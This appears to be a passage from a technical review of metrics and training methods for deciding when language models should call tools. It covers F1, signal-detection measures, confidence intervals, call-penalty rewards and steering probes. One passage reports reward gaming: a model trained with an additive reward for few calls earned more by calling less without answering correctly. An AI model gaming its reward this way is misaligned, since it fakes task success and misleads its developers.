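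Benchmarks differ in how they label a run with more than one error. *ToolCritic* (2025) notes that a premature call can lead to missing arguments, and reports only the primary error. *ToolMATH* (2026) and *MEDVISTAGYM* (2026) allow several labels per trace. *Beyond State Machines* (2026), a paper on network procedures, ranks errors by severity, so a run with both a wrong tool and a duplicate call counts only as a wrong tool. In ToolFailBench, the Qwen judge stops checking a control question once it finds any call, so it would not record ChatGPT's bad arguments. On questions that need a tool, the same judge checks for invented data before it checks for an ignored result, so an answer with both faults counts only as a fabrication.

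Counting only the first error can also make later steps look better than they are. *ToolWeaver* (2026) checks the tool before the arguments. Wrong arguments made up 10% to 20% of errors in its simpler groups of tasks but only 4.9% in the hardest group, where wrong tools made up 95%. *ToolWeaver* notes that this drop is artificial, because the model rarely chose the right tool and so its arguments were rarely checked. Dividing argument errors by the number of traces that reached the argument check would avoid the problem.

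Zheng and colleagues give each failure two labels, one for the visible symptom and one for its earliest source. If a model picks the wrong tool and then fills in its arguments, the symptom may be a wrong argument and the source a wrong tool. A program assigns both labels by fixed rules, which makes them repeatable. But the program traces a symptom to its source using a list of the errors that each deliberate disturbance is expected to cause, so the source label is partly an assumption. The method would be hard to apply to ordinary failures, where nobody knows in advance what went wrong.

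Decisive errors are difficult to identify for a different reason, which is that the evaluator has to decide what would have happened after the correction. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) assumes that the rest of the attempt then goes correctly. Under that assumption, even the harmless search in the example above would count as decisive, because the later calculation would come out right too. The rule would therefore give the same totals as counting first errors. A better test is to correct one step and let the model continue by itself. The evaluator would need to do this several times and compare the results with uncorrected reruns from the same point, because the model might have succeeded on a second try without the correction.

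## How should call errors and accuracy be reported together?

An evaluator who has labelled every question and logged every call can compute many scores from the same counts. Some scores rank the same models in opposite orders, so it matters which ones a benchmark publishes.

### The measures

Suppose a benchmark has 200 questions, and 100 of them need a tool. For simplicity, every model fails those 100 and gets the other 100 right when it doesn't use a tool, and it can make at most one call per question.

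For example, a policy of always calling a tool might get the right answer on 80% of the questions that need one, but turn a right answer into a wrong one on 10% of the rest.

Let $J$ be the number of justified calls, $M$ missed calls, $U$ unnecessary calls and $D$ correct direct answers. The table gives the always-call policy's scores on this benchmark and on a version in which 180 of the 200 questions need a tool.

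| Measure | Formula | 100 of 200 need a tool | 180 of 200 need a tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed-call rate | $M/(J+M)$ | 0% | 0% |
| Unnecessary-call rate | $U/(U+D)$ | 100% | 100% |
| Precision | $J/(J+U)$ | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Recall | $J/(J+M)$ | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| F1 | $2J/(2J+U+M)$ | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Accuracy of use | right answers after justified calls, divided by $J$ | 80% | 80% |
| Harmful-call rate | harmful calls, divided by $U+D$ | 10% | 10% |
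| Correct answers per call | all right answers, divided by all calls | 0.85 | 0.81 |

Recall is 100% minus the missed-call rate, so a report needs only one of them. Accuracy of use covers everything after a justified decision to call a tool. An evaluator can split it, for instance into the selection and argument errors that Noorain and colleagues count.

Reports of the harmful-call rate should state the denominator. When Wu and colleagues forced GPT-OSS-120B to search, 48 good answers got worse. That is 32% of the answers that a search could spoil, but about 10% of the 500 searches. The table uses the first kind of denominator because a rate based on all searches falls whenever a benchmark adds questions that need a tool.

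Some papers use the same names for different quantities. *FinMCP-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of financial tools, computes precision, recall and F1 over the set of tools a model uses. If a request needs a share price and an exchange rate, and the model fetches both plus the news, its precision is 2/3 and its recall is 1. These scores measure which tools the model chose, so they can't be compared with scores for deciding whether to call a tool.

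### What changes with the mix of questions

The always-call policy behaves identically in both columns, but its F1 rises from 0.67 to 0.95. Let $\pi$ be the share of questions that need a tool, $H$ the share of those on which the model calls, and $F$ the share of the other questions on which it calls (the unnecessary-call rate). Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi H}{\pi H + (1-\pi)F}, \qquad F_1 \text{ of always calling} = \frac{2\pi}{1+\pi}$$

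Neither $H$ nor $F$ depends on $\pi$, which is the main reason to publish them.

The problem is worse when the labels come from each model's own failures, because $\pi$ then differs between models on the same questions. In Cheng and colleagues' arithmetic test, 14% of the problems needed a tool for Qwen3-8B and 52% for Llama-3.2-3B. Calling the tool on every problem would give Qwen an F1 of 0.25 and Llama an F1 of 0.68.

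Precision is still useful for predicting how a product will behave, provided the mix of questions is realistic. Suppose a model called Eager calls a tool on 95% of the questions that need one and 45% of those that don't. Its precision on the even benchmark is 0.68. If only 10% of real requests need a tool, its precision in use would be 0.19, so about four in five of its calls would be unnecessary. Readers can calculate this from $H$, $F$ and the real mix, but not from a published precision of 0.68 alone.

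The two rates depend on which questions of each kind the benchmark contains. Replacing "What is 7 × 9?" with harder control questions would probably raise the unnecessary-call rate, even if the number of controls stayed the same.

Like F1, final accuracy can rank models differently depending on the mix of tasks. In *Beyond Task Success*, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested 27 models on 148 routine tasks and 43 tasks that required working out a strategy. Claude Haiku 5.5 solved 77.7% of the routine tasks and 25.6% of the strategic ones, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 solved 66.9% and 41.9%. Across all 191 tasks, Haiku leads by 66% to 61%, but Sonnet would lead by 54% to 52% if the two kinds of task counted equally.

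### Two models with the same accuracy

A second hypothetical model, Reluctant, calls a tool on 55% of the questions that need one and 5% of those that don't. On the even benchmark, Eager and Reluctant each make the right decision on 150 of the 200 questions.

| | Eager | Reluctant |
|---|---|---|
| Justified calls, missed calls | 95, 5 | 55, 45 |
| Unnecessary calls, correct direct answers | 45, 55 | 5, 95 |
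| Accuracy of the decision | 75% | 75% |
| F1 for calling | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| F1 for answering directly | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| $d'$ | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| $c$ | −0.76 | +0.76 |

F1 doesn't show whether Eager or Reluctant is better, because which one scores higher depends on whether the benchmark treats calling a tool or answering directly as the positive class. Accuracy doesn't show it either, because the two tie only on this mix of questions. If 180 of the 200 questions needed a tool, Eager would decide correctly on 91% and Reluctant on 59%, and if only 20 did, the figures would swap.

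The last two rows use the signal-detection measures from the section on restraint. For Eager, $z(0.95) = 1.64$ and $z(0.45) = -0.13$. $d'$ is the difference between them, 1.77, and $c$ is minus half their sum, −0.76. The two models are equally good at telling the cases apart and differ only in how readily they call.

Models with equal accuracy can still differ in $d'$, though. A third model that called on 75% of the questions that need a tool and 25% of the others would also be 75% accurate, but its $d'$ would be only 1.35. Accuracy understates how well Eager and Reluctant tell the cases apart, because Eager is strongly biased toward calling and Reluctant against it. An unbiased model with their $d'$ would decide correctly on about 81% of a benchmark in which half the questions need a tool.

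The formulas also work in reverse. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026), which applies them to human memory, gives

$$H = \Phi(d'/2 - c), \qquad F = \Phi(-d'/2 - c)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve. Dong and colleagues report a $d'$ of 1.63 for Qwen3-32B and 1.54 for Llama-3.3-70B on When2Call, with $c$ at +0.01 and −0.39. Converted back, Qwen calls on about 79% of the questions where it should and 20% of those where it shouldn't, and Llama on about 88% and 35%. Llama's main problem is its readiness to call.

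Dong and colleagues also changed that readiness directly, by adding a constant to the models' internal activations. This raised Mistral-Small-24B's call rate on a balanced sample of When2Call from 37% to 55% but lowered its accuracy by only 3 points. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), a paper on judging damaged buildings from images, similarly warns that when dangerous buildings are common in a test, a model that becomes readier to flag them can gain accuracy and F1 without getting better at recognizing them.

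These measures have problems too. They assume that the evidence for calling follows a bell curve with the same spread for both kinds of question. In tests with yes-or-no answers, $c$ also includes any preference for the word "yes" or "no". When Dong and colleagues reversed the wording of their questions so that "no" meant acting, they found that the apparent reluctance of four of the 16 models was mostly a preference for saying "no".

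Small, unequal groups cause another problem. A rate of 0% or 100% makes $z$ infinite, so Dong and colleagues add half a call to each count and one question to each total. With 180 questions that need a tool and 20 that don't, this gives the always-call policy rates of 180.5/181 and 20.5/21, and a $d'$ of about 0.8, even though it makes no distinction between the two kinds of question. Its $d'$ should be zero, as it is when the groups are equal in size. On their BFCL sample, with 80 questions of one kind and 36 of the other, always calling would give a $d'$ of about 0.3.

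### Correct answers per call

Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Acting Less is Reasoning More! Teaching Model to Act Efficiently*, proposed a single number that covers both accuracy and the amount of tool use. Their "tool productivity" divides the number of correct answers by the number of calls:

$$\text{productivity} = \frac{\text{correct answers}}{\text{tool calls}}$$

They used it to compare OTC, a reinforcement learning method that rewards correct answers more if the model makes fewer calls, with Search-R1, which rewards only correctness. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-3B on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, with two training algorithms, PPO and GRPO.

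| System | Correct | Searches per question | Correct answers per search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 (PPO) | 40.3% | 1.74 | 0.23 |
| OTC (PPO) | 35.5% | 1.01 | 0.35 |
| Search-R1 (GRPO) | 40.4% | 1.43 | 0.28 |
| OTC (GRPO) | 44.4% | 1.01 | 0.44 |
| One search for every question | 34.8% | 1.00 | 0.35 |

Productivity rose by 51% with PPO and 55% with GRPO, but accuracy fell by about 5 points with PPO and rose by 4 with GRPO. The PPO version also had almost the same accuracy, number of searches and productivity as a simple system that searches once for every question. Its productivity gain seems to come from dropping repeated searches, and is not evidence that it learned which questions to search on.

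In the worked example, the model that gets more answers wrong has the higher productivity. Suppose both models get 80% of their justified calls right, 5 of Eager's 45 unnecessary calls make the answer wrong, and none of Reluctant's do. Eager then gives 171 correct answers with 140 calls, a productivity of 1.22 correct answers per call. Reluctant gives 144 with 60 calls, a productivity of 2.40.

A model that made a single successful call and answered everything else from memory would get a productivity score of 101, with a final accuracy of 50.5%. A model that never calls has no productivity score, and Wang and colleagues leave those cells of their table blank. Sun and colleagues compare settings of the same model by the accuracy lost per saved call, which at least shows the loss of accuracy.

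The number of calls is also an imperfect measure of cost. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Terra each solved 138 of the 148 routine tasks. Astra averaged 14.7 calls per task and Terra 18.6, so Astra was more efficient by call count. But Terra used about a third fewer tokens (224,000 against 331,000) and made about twice as many calls per turn. Which model is cheaper depends on the prices of calls and tokens.

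### One score or several?

A leaderboard needs one number to rank models, and reinforcement learning needs one reward for each attempt. People choosing a model also have to weigh its errors against each other, and a published formula at least lets them see the weights.

Developers trying to improve a model need the separate rates, because a combined score can't show that Eager should call tools less often and Reluctant more often.

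A poorly chosen combination of call errors and accuracy can also reward a model for never calling a tool. For example, a benchmark might average final accuracy with the share of questions answered without a call, with the aim of rewarding both correct answers and restraint.

| | Always call | Eager | Reluctant | Never call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 85% | 85.5% | 72% | 50% |
| Questions without a call | 0% | 30% | 70% | 100% |
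| Average of the two | 42.5% | 57.8% | 71% | 75% |

Never calling a tool gets the highest average score, even though half the answers are wrong. The average counts one avoided call as much as one correct answer, which few users would accept.

Such a weight is easier to judge when it's stated in dollars. The next table shows the total cost of the 200 questions if each wrong answer costs $1.

| Price of a call | Always call | Eager | Reluctant | Never call |
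|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cent | $32.00 | $30.40 | $56.60 | $100 |
| 50 cents | $130 | $99 | $86 | $100 |
| $1 | $230 | $169 | $116 | $100 |

The bottom row ranks the policies in the same order as the average. Eager is the cheapest policy when a call costs less than about 34 cents, Reluctant is the cheapest between about 34 and 73 cents, and never calling is the cheapest above that. A single score with a stated price is therefore informative for anyone who faces roughly that price. The 10% weight that BFCL gives to irrelevance is harder to interpret because it doesn't correspond to any stated cost.

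Costs also determine how ready a model should be to call. *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (2020), a paper on warning systems, notes that the best threshold follows from the costs of the outcomes and how common the signal is. If a missed call costs $C_M$ and an unnecessary one costs $C_U$, then under the bell-curve assumption the best value of $c$ is

$$c^* = \frac{1}{d'}\ln\frac{(1-\pi)\,C_U}{\pi\,C_M}$$

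If half the tasks need a call and missed calls are four times as harmful as unnecessary ones, $c^*$ is −0.78 for a $d'$ of 1.77. Eager's criterion is almost exactly that, so its bias toward calling would be ideal for a user with those priorities. Reluctant would suit a user for whom unnecessary calls are four times as harmful as missed ones.

Wang and colleagues ran into the problem of gaming in training. When they added a reward for few calls to the reward for correctness, the model earned more by calling less without answering correctly. They multiplied the two instead, so that a wrong answer earns nothing. In the PPO version, a correct answer after $m$ calls earns

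$$\cos\left(\frac{m\pi}{2m+k}\right)$$

where $\pi$ is the usual constant and $k$ is the maximum number of calls, which was four for search. A correct answer earns 1 without a call and 0.87 after one. On the 200 questions, Eager would average 0.78, always calling 0.74, Reluctant 0.69 and never calling 0.50.

Multiplication helps, but the combined score still depends on the mix of questions. If only 20 of the 200 questions needed a tool, never calling would score 0.90 and beat Eager's 0.87. Any combined score should therefore appear next to the scores of both trivial policies. The same applies to the share of the hindsight optimum that a model achieves, which is also affected by luck in the optimum.

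On balance, papers should report the separate rates first. Readers can use them to compute a combined score with their own weights and mix of questions, but they can't recover the rates from a combined score.

### A minimal table

The table below shows the results for the worked example, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The trivial policies are baselines, and the final accuracy of the policy that never calls a tool is the accuracy without tools.

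| | Eager | Reluctant | Always call | Never call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy (200 questions) | 85.5% (80–90) | 72% (65–78) | 85% | 50% |
| Missed-call rate (100) | 5% (2–11) | 45% (36–55) | 0% | 100% |
| Unnecessary-call rate (100) | 45% (36–55) | 5% (2–11) | 100% | 0% |
| Accuracy of use (justified calls) | 80% of 95 (71–87) | 80% of 55 (68–88) | 80% of 100 | – |
| Harmful-call rate (100) | 5% (2–11) | 0% (0–4) | 10% | 0% |
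| Calls per question | 0.70 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0 |

Eager has about the same final accuracy as always calling, but the other rows show that it makes 60 fewer calls and spoils half as many answers.

The table should come with a description of the harness. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* found that scores can change substantially with the random seed, the system prompt and how the software carries earlier turns forward, and that papers often don't document these choices.

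Intervals matter most for the control questions, since many benchmarks have few of them. The usual 95% interval is $\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, where $\hat p$ is the observed rate and $n$ is the number of questions. With one unnecessary call on 20 control questions, the interval runs from −5% to 15%, which includes impossible negative rates. With no unnecessary calls, it shrinks to exactly 0%, although 20 questions can't prove that the model never makes one. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found both faults on a tool-use benchmark with 20 questions. In their simulations with 100 questions, 95% intervals contained the true value 92.5% of the time.

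They recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which is just as easy to compute:

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

The intervals in the table above use this formula. The next table shows how much they depend on the number of control questions.

| Observed unnecessary-call rate | 20 controls | 100 controls | 500 controls |
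|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0–16% | 0–4% | 0–1% |
| 5% | 1–24% | 2–11% | 3–7% |
| 45% | 26–66% | 36–55% | 41–49% |

When 180 of the benchmark's questions need a tool, only 20 controls remain, so Eager's unnecessary-call rate could be between about a quarter and two-thirds. Published benchmarks have similar limits. A perfect score on BFCL's 16 relevance questions is compatible with a true accuracy of 81%. ToolFailBench's 250 controls give a more precise estimate, and a model that makes no unnecessary calls on them probably has a true unnecessary-call rate below 1.5%.

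Intervals also help readers judge small differences in accuracy. *AdaTIR* (2026), which reports accuracy, calls and productivity side by side, criticizes OTC for losing 14.2% of its accuracy. That matches a fall from 23.3% to 20.0% for a small Qwen model on the 2024 AIME competition. The test has 30 problems, so the difference is one problem.

F1 has no comparably simple formula for its interval. Bowyer and colleagues suggest Bayesian methods for such scores, which here could mean drawing many plausible values of $H$ and $F$ and computing F1 for each pair. They also show that intervals are too narrow when several questions share a source, such as a passage. The same would apply to 100 control questions written from five templates, which may contain little more information than five questions.

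## What happens when models are trained or prompted to call less?

Developers often train tool-using models by reinforcement learning. The model attempts each question several times, each attempt earns a reward, and training makes the better-rewarded attempts more likely. If the reward depends only on the final answer, as the score does in an accuracy-only benchmark, a correct answer earns the same reward with ten tool calls as with none.

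### What the reward leaves out

GRPO, a common training method, compares the attempts at one question with each other. Attempt $i$, with reward $r_i$, gets the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma}$$

where $\bar r$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If a model answers 7 × 9 correctly in all 16 attempts and uses a calculator in ten of them, every $r_i - \bar r$ is zero, so nothing discourages the ten calls.

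*The Tool-Overuse Illusion* similarly argues that when calls carry no penalty, a model that maximizes its reward should call a tool even if this raises its chance of being right by only one in 10,000. This explains why a model might check answers it is nearly sure of, but not why it would call more often where the tool adds nothing, since the reward is then the same with or without the call.

The paper's evidence comes from training Qwen2.5 models of three sizes to solve competition problems with Python. On AIME problems, the 7B model's tool-call turns roughly tripled during training, from 2.2 to 6.8. The paper's introduction puts the rise at 65%, but that figure matches the gap in calls on simple GSM8K questions between its models trained to use tools and its general open models.

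Many of the extra calls may have been useful, because the 7B model solved 10% of the 2024 AIME problems with tools before training and 40% after. Unnecessary calls are easier to recognize on GSM8K, where the evidence is mixed. Under the same answer-only reward, the 7B model's turns rose from 1.5 to 2.2, while the 32B model's fell from 1.0 to 0.5.

Other training runs also gave conflicting results. A 7B model trained with Search-R1, which rewards only correct answers, made 3.3 searches per question on Natural Questions, according to Wang and colleagues. *OpenThinkIMG* (2025) trained a model to use image tools, and its calls fell from about 0.63 per question to between 0.10 and 0.12. The paper attributes the drop to an implicit penalty on superfluous calls. Rewarding only correct answers can therefore lead to overuse, but doesn't always.

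### Putting a price on calls

*The Tool-Overuse Illusion* also tests a "balanced" reward. A wrong answer earns −1, and a correct one earns 1 minus 0.05 for each call. If the model is right with probability $p$ unaided and $q$ after one call, answering directly earns $2p - 1$ on average and calling earns $1.95q - 1$. Calling earns more when $p < 0.975q$, so a small improvement in accuracy is enough to justify a call.

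| Model and reward | GSM8K (turns) | AIME 2024 (turns) | AIME 2025 (turns) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, answer only | 92.3% (2.2) | 40.0% (4.5) | 23.3% (8.6) |
| 7B, balanced | 92.4% (0.3) | 35.8% (2.3) | 24.2% (2.5) |
| 32B, answer only | 94.1% (0.5) | 56.9% (3.2) | 54.7% (4.1) |
| 32B, balanced | 94.9% (0.1) | 59.2% (1.5) | 53.3% (1.7) |

The paper reports 66.7% fewer turns for the 7B model and 60.7% fewer for the 32B model, though the 32B reduction is about 58% when calculated from the table. Average accuracy changed by about one point or less.

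The comparison is confounded because the balanced models started from models already trained with the answer-only reward. Another table in the paper reports runs with different numbers of attempts per question, supposedly under the balanced reward. Those models make 4.7 to 5.1 calls, which looks much more like the answer-only reward, and their average accuracy is 55% to 60%. If those runs did use the answer-only reward, further training with it would have added 3 to 8 points of accuracy that the balanced 7B model didn't gain.

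OTC, Wang and colleagues' reward from the previous section, also has a GRPO version. It compares the number of calls in each attempt with $n$, the fewest calls in any correct attempt at the question so far. A correct answer gets a reward of 1 with $n$ calls and 0.87 with twice as many.

OTC worked better on Qwen2.5-7B than on the 3B model whose accuracy fell in the previous section. The table compares it with Search-R1.

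| Qwen2.5-7B | Natural Questions (searches) | HotpotQA (searches) |
|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 (PPO) | 44.9% (3.28) | 38.0% (3.74) |
| OTC (PPO) | 44.6% (1.04) | 38.3% (1.46) |
| Search-R1 (GRPO) | 39.9% (1.70) | 34.1% (2.11) |
| OTC (GRPO) | 44.4% (0.99) | 36.6% (1.01) |

OTC's results on TriviaQA, which it didn't train on, are better evidence that the model searches selectively than an average of about one search per question, which could mean one search for every question. The GRPO version averaged 0.43 searches per question on TriviaQA, so it skipped searching on at least 57% of the questions, and it scored 59.7% against Search-R1's 57.8%. The reward may not be the only cause of these results, because Wang and colleagues also changed the prompt to ask for searches only when necessary.

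Many answers also changed even though overall accuracy stayed stable. For 6.5% of the questions in Natural Questions, the PPO version of the 7B model was correct and Search-R1 was wrong, and for 6.9% the reverse was true. Any two separately trained models will differ on some questions, but any harm from missed searches would be among that 6.9%.

### Charging only when the tool isn't needed

Applying the same penalty to every call can discourage useful ones. *AdaTIR* identifies another problem with adding a call penalty to GRPO. Suppose all 16 attempts are correct, eight use one call and the other eight use none, and each call reduces the reward by 0.05. The rewards are 0.95 and 1, with a standard deviation of 0.025, so the advantages are −1 and +1. A correct answer with one call is then penalized as heavily as a wrong answer in a group where half the answers are wrong.

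AdaTIR calculates separate advantages for correctness and for tool calls, and limits the size of the advantage for tool calls. It penalizes calls only on questions that more than 20% of the model's attempts get right. The paper describes these questions as simple, although they include many that the model usually fails. Compared with ordinary GRPO, AdaTIR reduced Qwen2.5-7B's average number of calls on GSM8K from 0.83 to 0.02 and raised its accuracy from 91.0% to 92.8%. On the 2024 AIME, average calls fell from 2.02 to 1.45 and accuracy rose from 33.8% to 37.1%.

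Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Not to Act*, measure need during training. Their method, EAPO, forbids tools in at least two of every 16 attempts. If one of those attempts succeeds, every call in the other attempts lowers the reward. With $d$ as the share of attempts that fail, the reward for an attempt is

$$\left[d + (1-d)\,e^{-\beta(m - m_{\min})}\right]R$$

where $R$ is the ordinary reward, $m$ is the number of calls, $m_{\min}$ is the fewest calls in a correct attempt, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty fades as $d$ approaches 1, so the model can still explore with tools on hard questions. Two attempts are a noisy test of need, though. A model that is right 30% of the time unaided has a 51% chance of at least one success.

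Training Qwen2.5-7B with EAPO instead of GRPO cut its average number of calls on four sets of factual questions from 2.87 to 2.08 and raised its average score from 46.8 to 51.6. On mathematics, accuracy rose by 3 points, but calls also rose, from 0.96 to 0.99. The EAPO-trained model still made 1.01 calls per problem on GSM8K, and most of these were probably redundant, because the original model had solved 90.2% of the problems without tools.

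### Training on examples

Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025), in *SMART*, trained models on worked examples. GPT-4o split each question into steps and marked each step as needing a tool or not, using the source data as a guide. It then wrote out the solution with a reason for each decision. The researchers kept only questions with both kinds of step, such as a mathematics problem that mixes simple sums with a difficult calculation. They trained five models on nearly 5,000 questions and compared them with the same models before training, with and without tools. These are the results on 400 mathematics problems:

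| Model | No tools | Tools, before training (calls) | Tools, after training (calls) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 17.25% | 13.25% (3.90) | 22.75% (0.60) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.00% | 51.00% (1.93) | 54.75% (0.88) |
| Mistral-Nemo 12B | 47.00% | 46.00% (2.35) | 49.50% (0.82) |
| Mistral-Small 24B | 72.25% | 76.00% (1.55) | 69.75% (0.79) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70.00% | 67.50% (3.53) | 72.50% (0.94) |

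Mistral-Small was the only model whose accuracy fell after training. It was also the only one that tools had helped before training, so it may have stopped making calls it needed.

The headline result is 24% fewer calls and 37% better performance, averaged over mathematics, recent facts and vague requests. The average for calls combines decreases and increases. On vague requests, where the useful tool is a question to the user, Mistral-Nemo went from 1.80 questions per request to 3.34, and the share of key missing details it recovered rose from 31% to 78%. A model that calls less on arithmetic and asks more when details are missing has probably learned something about when tools are needed, which a uniform cut in calls wouldn't show.

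Qian and colleagues also report an overuse rate, the share of all questions that the model can answer unaided but calls a tool for anyway. Llama-3.1-8B's rate on GSM8K fell from 66% to 38%. On the harder mathematics problems the rate barely changed, from 35.6% to 35.2%, even though calls per problem more than halved. The model made fewer repeated calls on those problems, but it was about as likely as before to make at least one call it didn't need.

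*The Tool-Overuse Illusion* ran each model 1,024 times without tools on the GSM8K training problems to find out what it could already do. The paper then used preference training on pairs of attempts at the same problem, teaching each model to prefer correct attempts with at most one tool call over attempts with many. Turns fell by 82.8% for ReTool-32B, the figure in the abstract, but by only 22.7% for Qwen3-8B.

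ReTool-32B also became more accurate on all three test sets, rising from 87.3% to 94.2% on GSM8K. Qwen3-8B gained 3.5 points on GSM8K and 6.7 on the 2025 AIME but lost 10 on the 2024 AIME. Each AIME set has only 30 problems, so the 2025 gain amounts to two problems and the 2024 loss to three.

Training a model to call tools only when it needs them doesn't always reduce calls. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on direct answers to tasks it could solve unaided and on tool-using solutions to the rest. With 6,000 examples, calls rose from 0.94 to 1.00 per task, and accuracy rose by about a point. Training can also suppress calls whether or not a tool is needed, as in WTU-Eval's fine-tuning on questions that never needed one and, to a lesser extent, When2Call's training.

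### Asking for fewer calls

A developer can also simply tell the model to call less. On When2Tool, Sun and colleagues compared a neutral prompt with several others, including one that said tools were expensive and should be used sparingly. They measured the accuracy lost per saved call:

$$\text{cost} = \frac{\text{accuracy lost, in percentage points}}{\text{calls saved per task}}$$

When prompted to call tools sparingly, Qwen3-4B lost 17.3 right answers for every 100 calls saved on easy tasks, 24.1 on medium tasks and 42.4 on hard ones. The prompt therefore removed many calls that the model needed.

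The gap between easy and hard tasks makes the prompt look less selective than it was. Deleting calls at random would also do more harm on hard tasks, because the model needs more of its calls there. The number of calls removed at each difficulty level is a more direct measure. Averaged over six models, the prompt removed 55 calls per 100 easy tasks and 35 per 100 hard ones, so it was somewhat selective.

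The effect varied a lot between models. The last column of this table is for a method described below.

| Model | Neutral prompt (calls) | Told to call sparingly (calls) | Probe (calls) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 89.2% (2,118) | 70.7% (484) | 88.5% (1,309) |
| Qwen3-14B | 93.7% (2,211) | 77.3% (1,020) | 92.4% (1,227) |
| Qwen3-32B | 94.1% (2,404) | 93.3% (1,912) | 90.1% (1,155) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.5% (3,708) | 81.4% (2,868) | 69.7% (2,381) |
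| Llama-3.3-70B | 83.1% (4,377) | 84.2% (3,431) | 88.3% (2,871) |

Both Llama models became slightly more accurate when told to call tools sparingly, because many of the calls they made without that instruction were useless or harmful.

Sun and colleagues also told the models to reason about whether they needed a tool before acting. For Qwen3-14B, this cut calls by 28% and accuracy by less than two points. The Llama models wrote that they would call a tool but never produced a valid call. Llama-3.3-70B's calls fell from 4,377 to zero and its accuracy from 83.1% to 47.9%, while Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2%. These failures appear in the log as missed calls, although in many cases the model had apparently made the right decision about whether to call a tool and then failed to carry it out.

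### Steering with a probe

The same researchers also tried to steer the models with a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to a model's hidden states before the model writes anything. They trained one probe per model on 900 tasks to predict which tasks the model would fail without tools. On the test tasks, the probes' AUROC was between 0.89 and 0.96, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

The harness uses the prediction to write the first sentence of the model's reply. If the probe's estimate of need is below a chosen threshold, the reply begins "I can solve this directly without using a tool." Otherwise it begins with a statement that the model needs a tool. The model continues from there and may still do the opposite.

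With a threshold of 0.5, calls fell by 38% on average and accuracy by 1.7 points. The probe removed 66 calls per 100 easy tasks and 24 per 100 hard ones, so it was more selective than the prompt. It also did better than asking the model whether it could solve the task. At about 0.76 calls per task, Qwen3-4B scored 90.4% with the probe and 87.1% with its own yes-or-no answer.

The average loss of 1.7 points includes a fall of 9.8 points for Llama-3.1-8B and a rise of 5.2 for Llama-3.3-70B, and neither change seems to have much to do with predicting when a call is needed. Llama-3.1-8B scored about 69% even at a threshold that left 3,027 of its calls in place, so the added sentence probably did harm. When the harness instead forced the output to open in the format of a call or an answer, the model scored 79.9% at the same threshold. Llama-3.3-70B mostly did not follow the sentence and scored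 88% to 89% at every threshold. The Qwen models are better evidence, since their calls fell by 21% to 52% and their accuracy changed by +0.1 to −4.0 points.

The method also cut Qwen3-4B's searches on standard question sets by up to 56%. The largest reduction was on 2WikiMultihopQA, where searches fell from 670 to 297 on 250 questions and accuracy rose from 36.4% to 39.2%. But a prompt saying that tool use was mandatory cut searches to 312, with 36.0% accuracy. Most of the reduction therefore did not require a probe, and much of it must have come from fewer repeated searches.

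### Need or difficulty?

When2Tool has easy, medium and hard tasks by design, so a probe could get a good AUROC just by recognizing the level. Scores within each level rule out the simplest version of this explanation:

| Tasks | AUROC across the six models |
|---|---|
| Easy only | 0.86–0.96 |
| Medium only | 0.83–0.91 |
| Hard only | 0.88–0.96 |

Even among easy tasks alone, where the difficulty level can't help, the probe separates the tasks the model fails from those it solves. But it could be detecting the type of task. Each level mixes 15 types, and a model may nearly always fail to recall a hash but nearly always give the right number of days in April. Scores within a single type and level would test this, but Sun and colleagues don't report them. They did train probes on three of the five types in each category and got similar results, but the test included those three types.

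A second probe was trained only to distinguish easy tasks from hard ones. On Qwen3-4B, it reached 85.5% accuracy with 0.64 calls per task, while the probe trained on need labels reached 88.5% with 0.58. Need labels helped, though the difficulty probe was also trained on a third less data, with no medium tasks.

Without retraining, the When2Tool probe predicted whether a tool call was needed on six sets of search questions, with an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.80. The signal it detects seems to carry over to ordinary questions, though the probe was less accurate on them.

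### What a fall in calls leaves open

Many of these studies use GSM8K, where missing a needed call barely lowers the score. Figures in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* imply that the original Qwen2.5-7B solves 91.6% of the problems without tools. Python raised its accuracy by 14 points on the 85 problems it usually failed, which is less than one point over the full 1,319. Models trained from it scored 92.0% with EAPO (1.01 calls per problem), 92.4% with the balanced reward (0.3) and 92.8% with AdaTIR (0.02). A model that never called a tool would have scored nearly as well, so stable accuracy on GSM8K doesn't show that a model kept the calls it needed.

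Fewer calls can also be the wrong goal. On When2Tool's tasks with three linked steps, the Llama models made too few calls. The probe raised Llama-3.1-8B's calls from 1,005 to 1,361 and its accuracy from 40.2% to 60.2%. *Toward Effective Tool-Integrated Reasoning via Self-Evolved Preference Learning* (Chen, Dong and Dou, 2026) lists both too few and too many calls among the faults of tool-using models.

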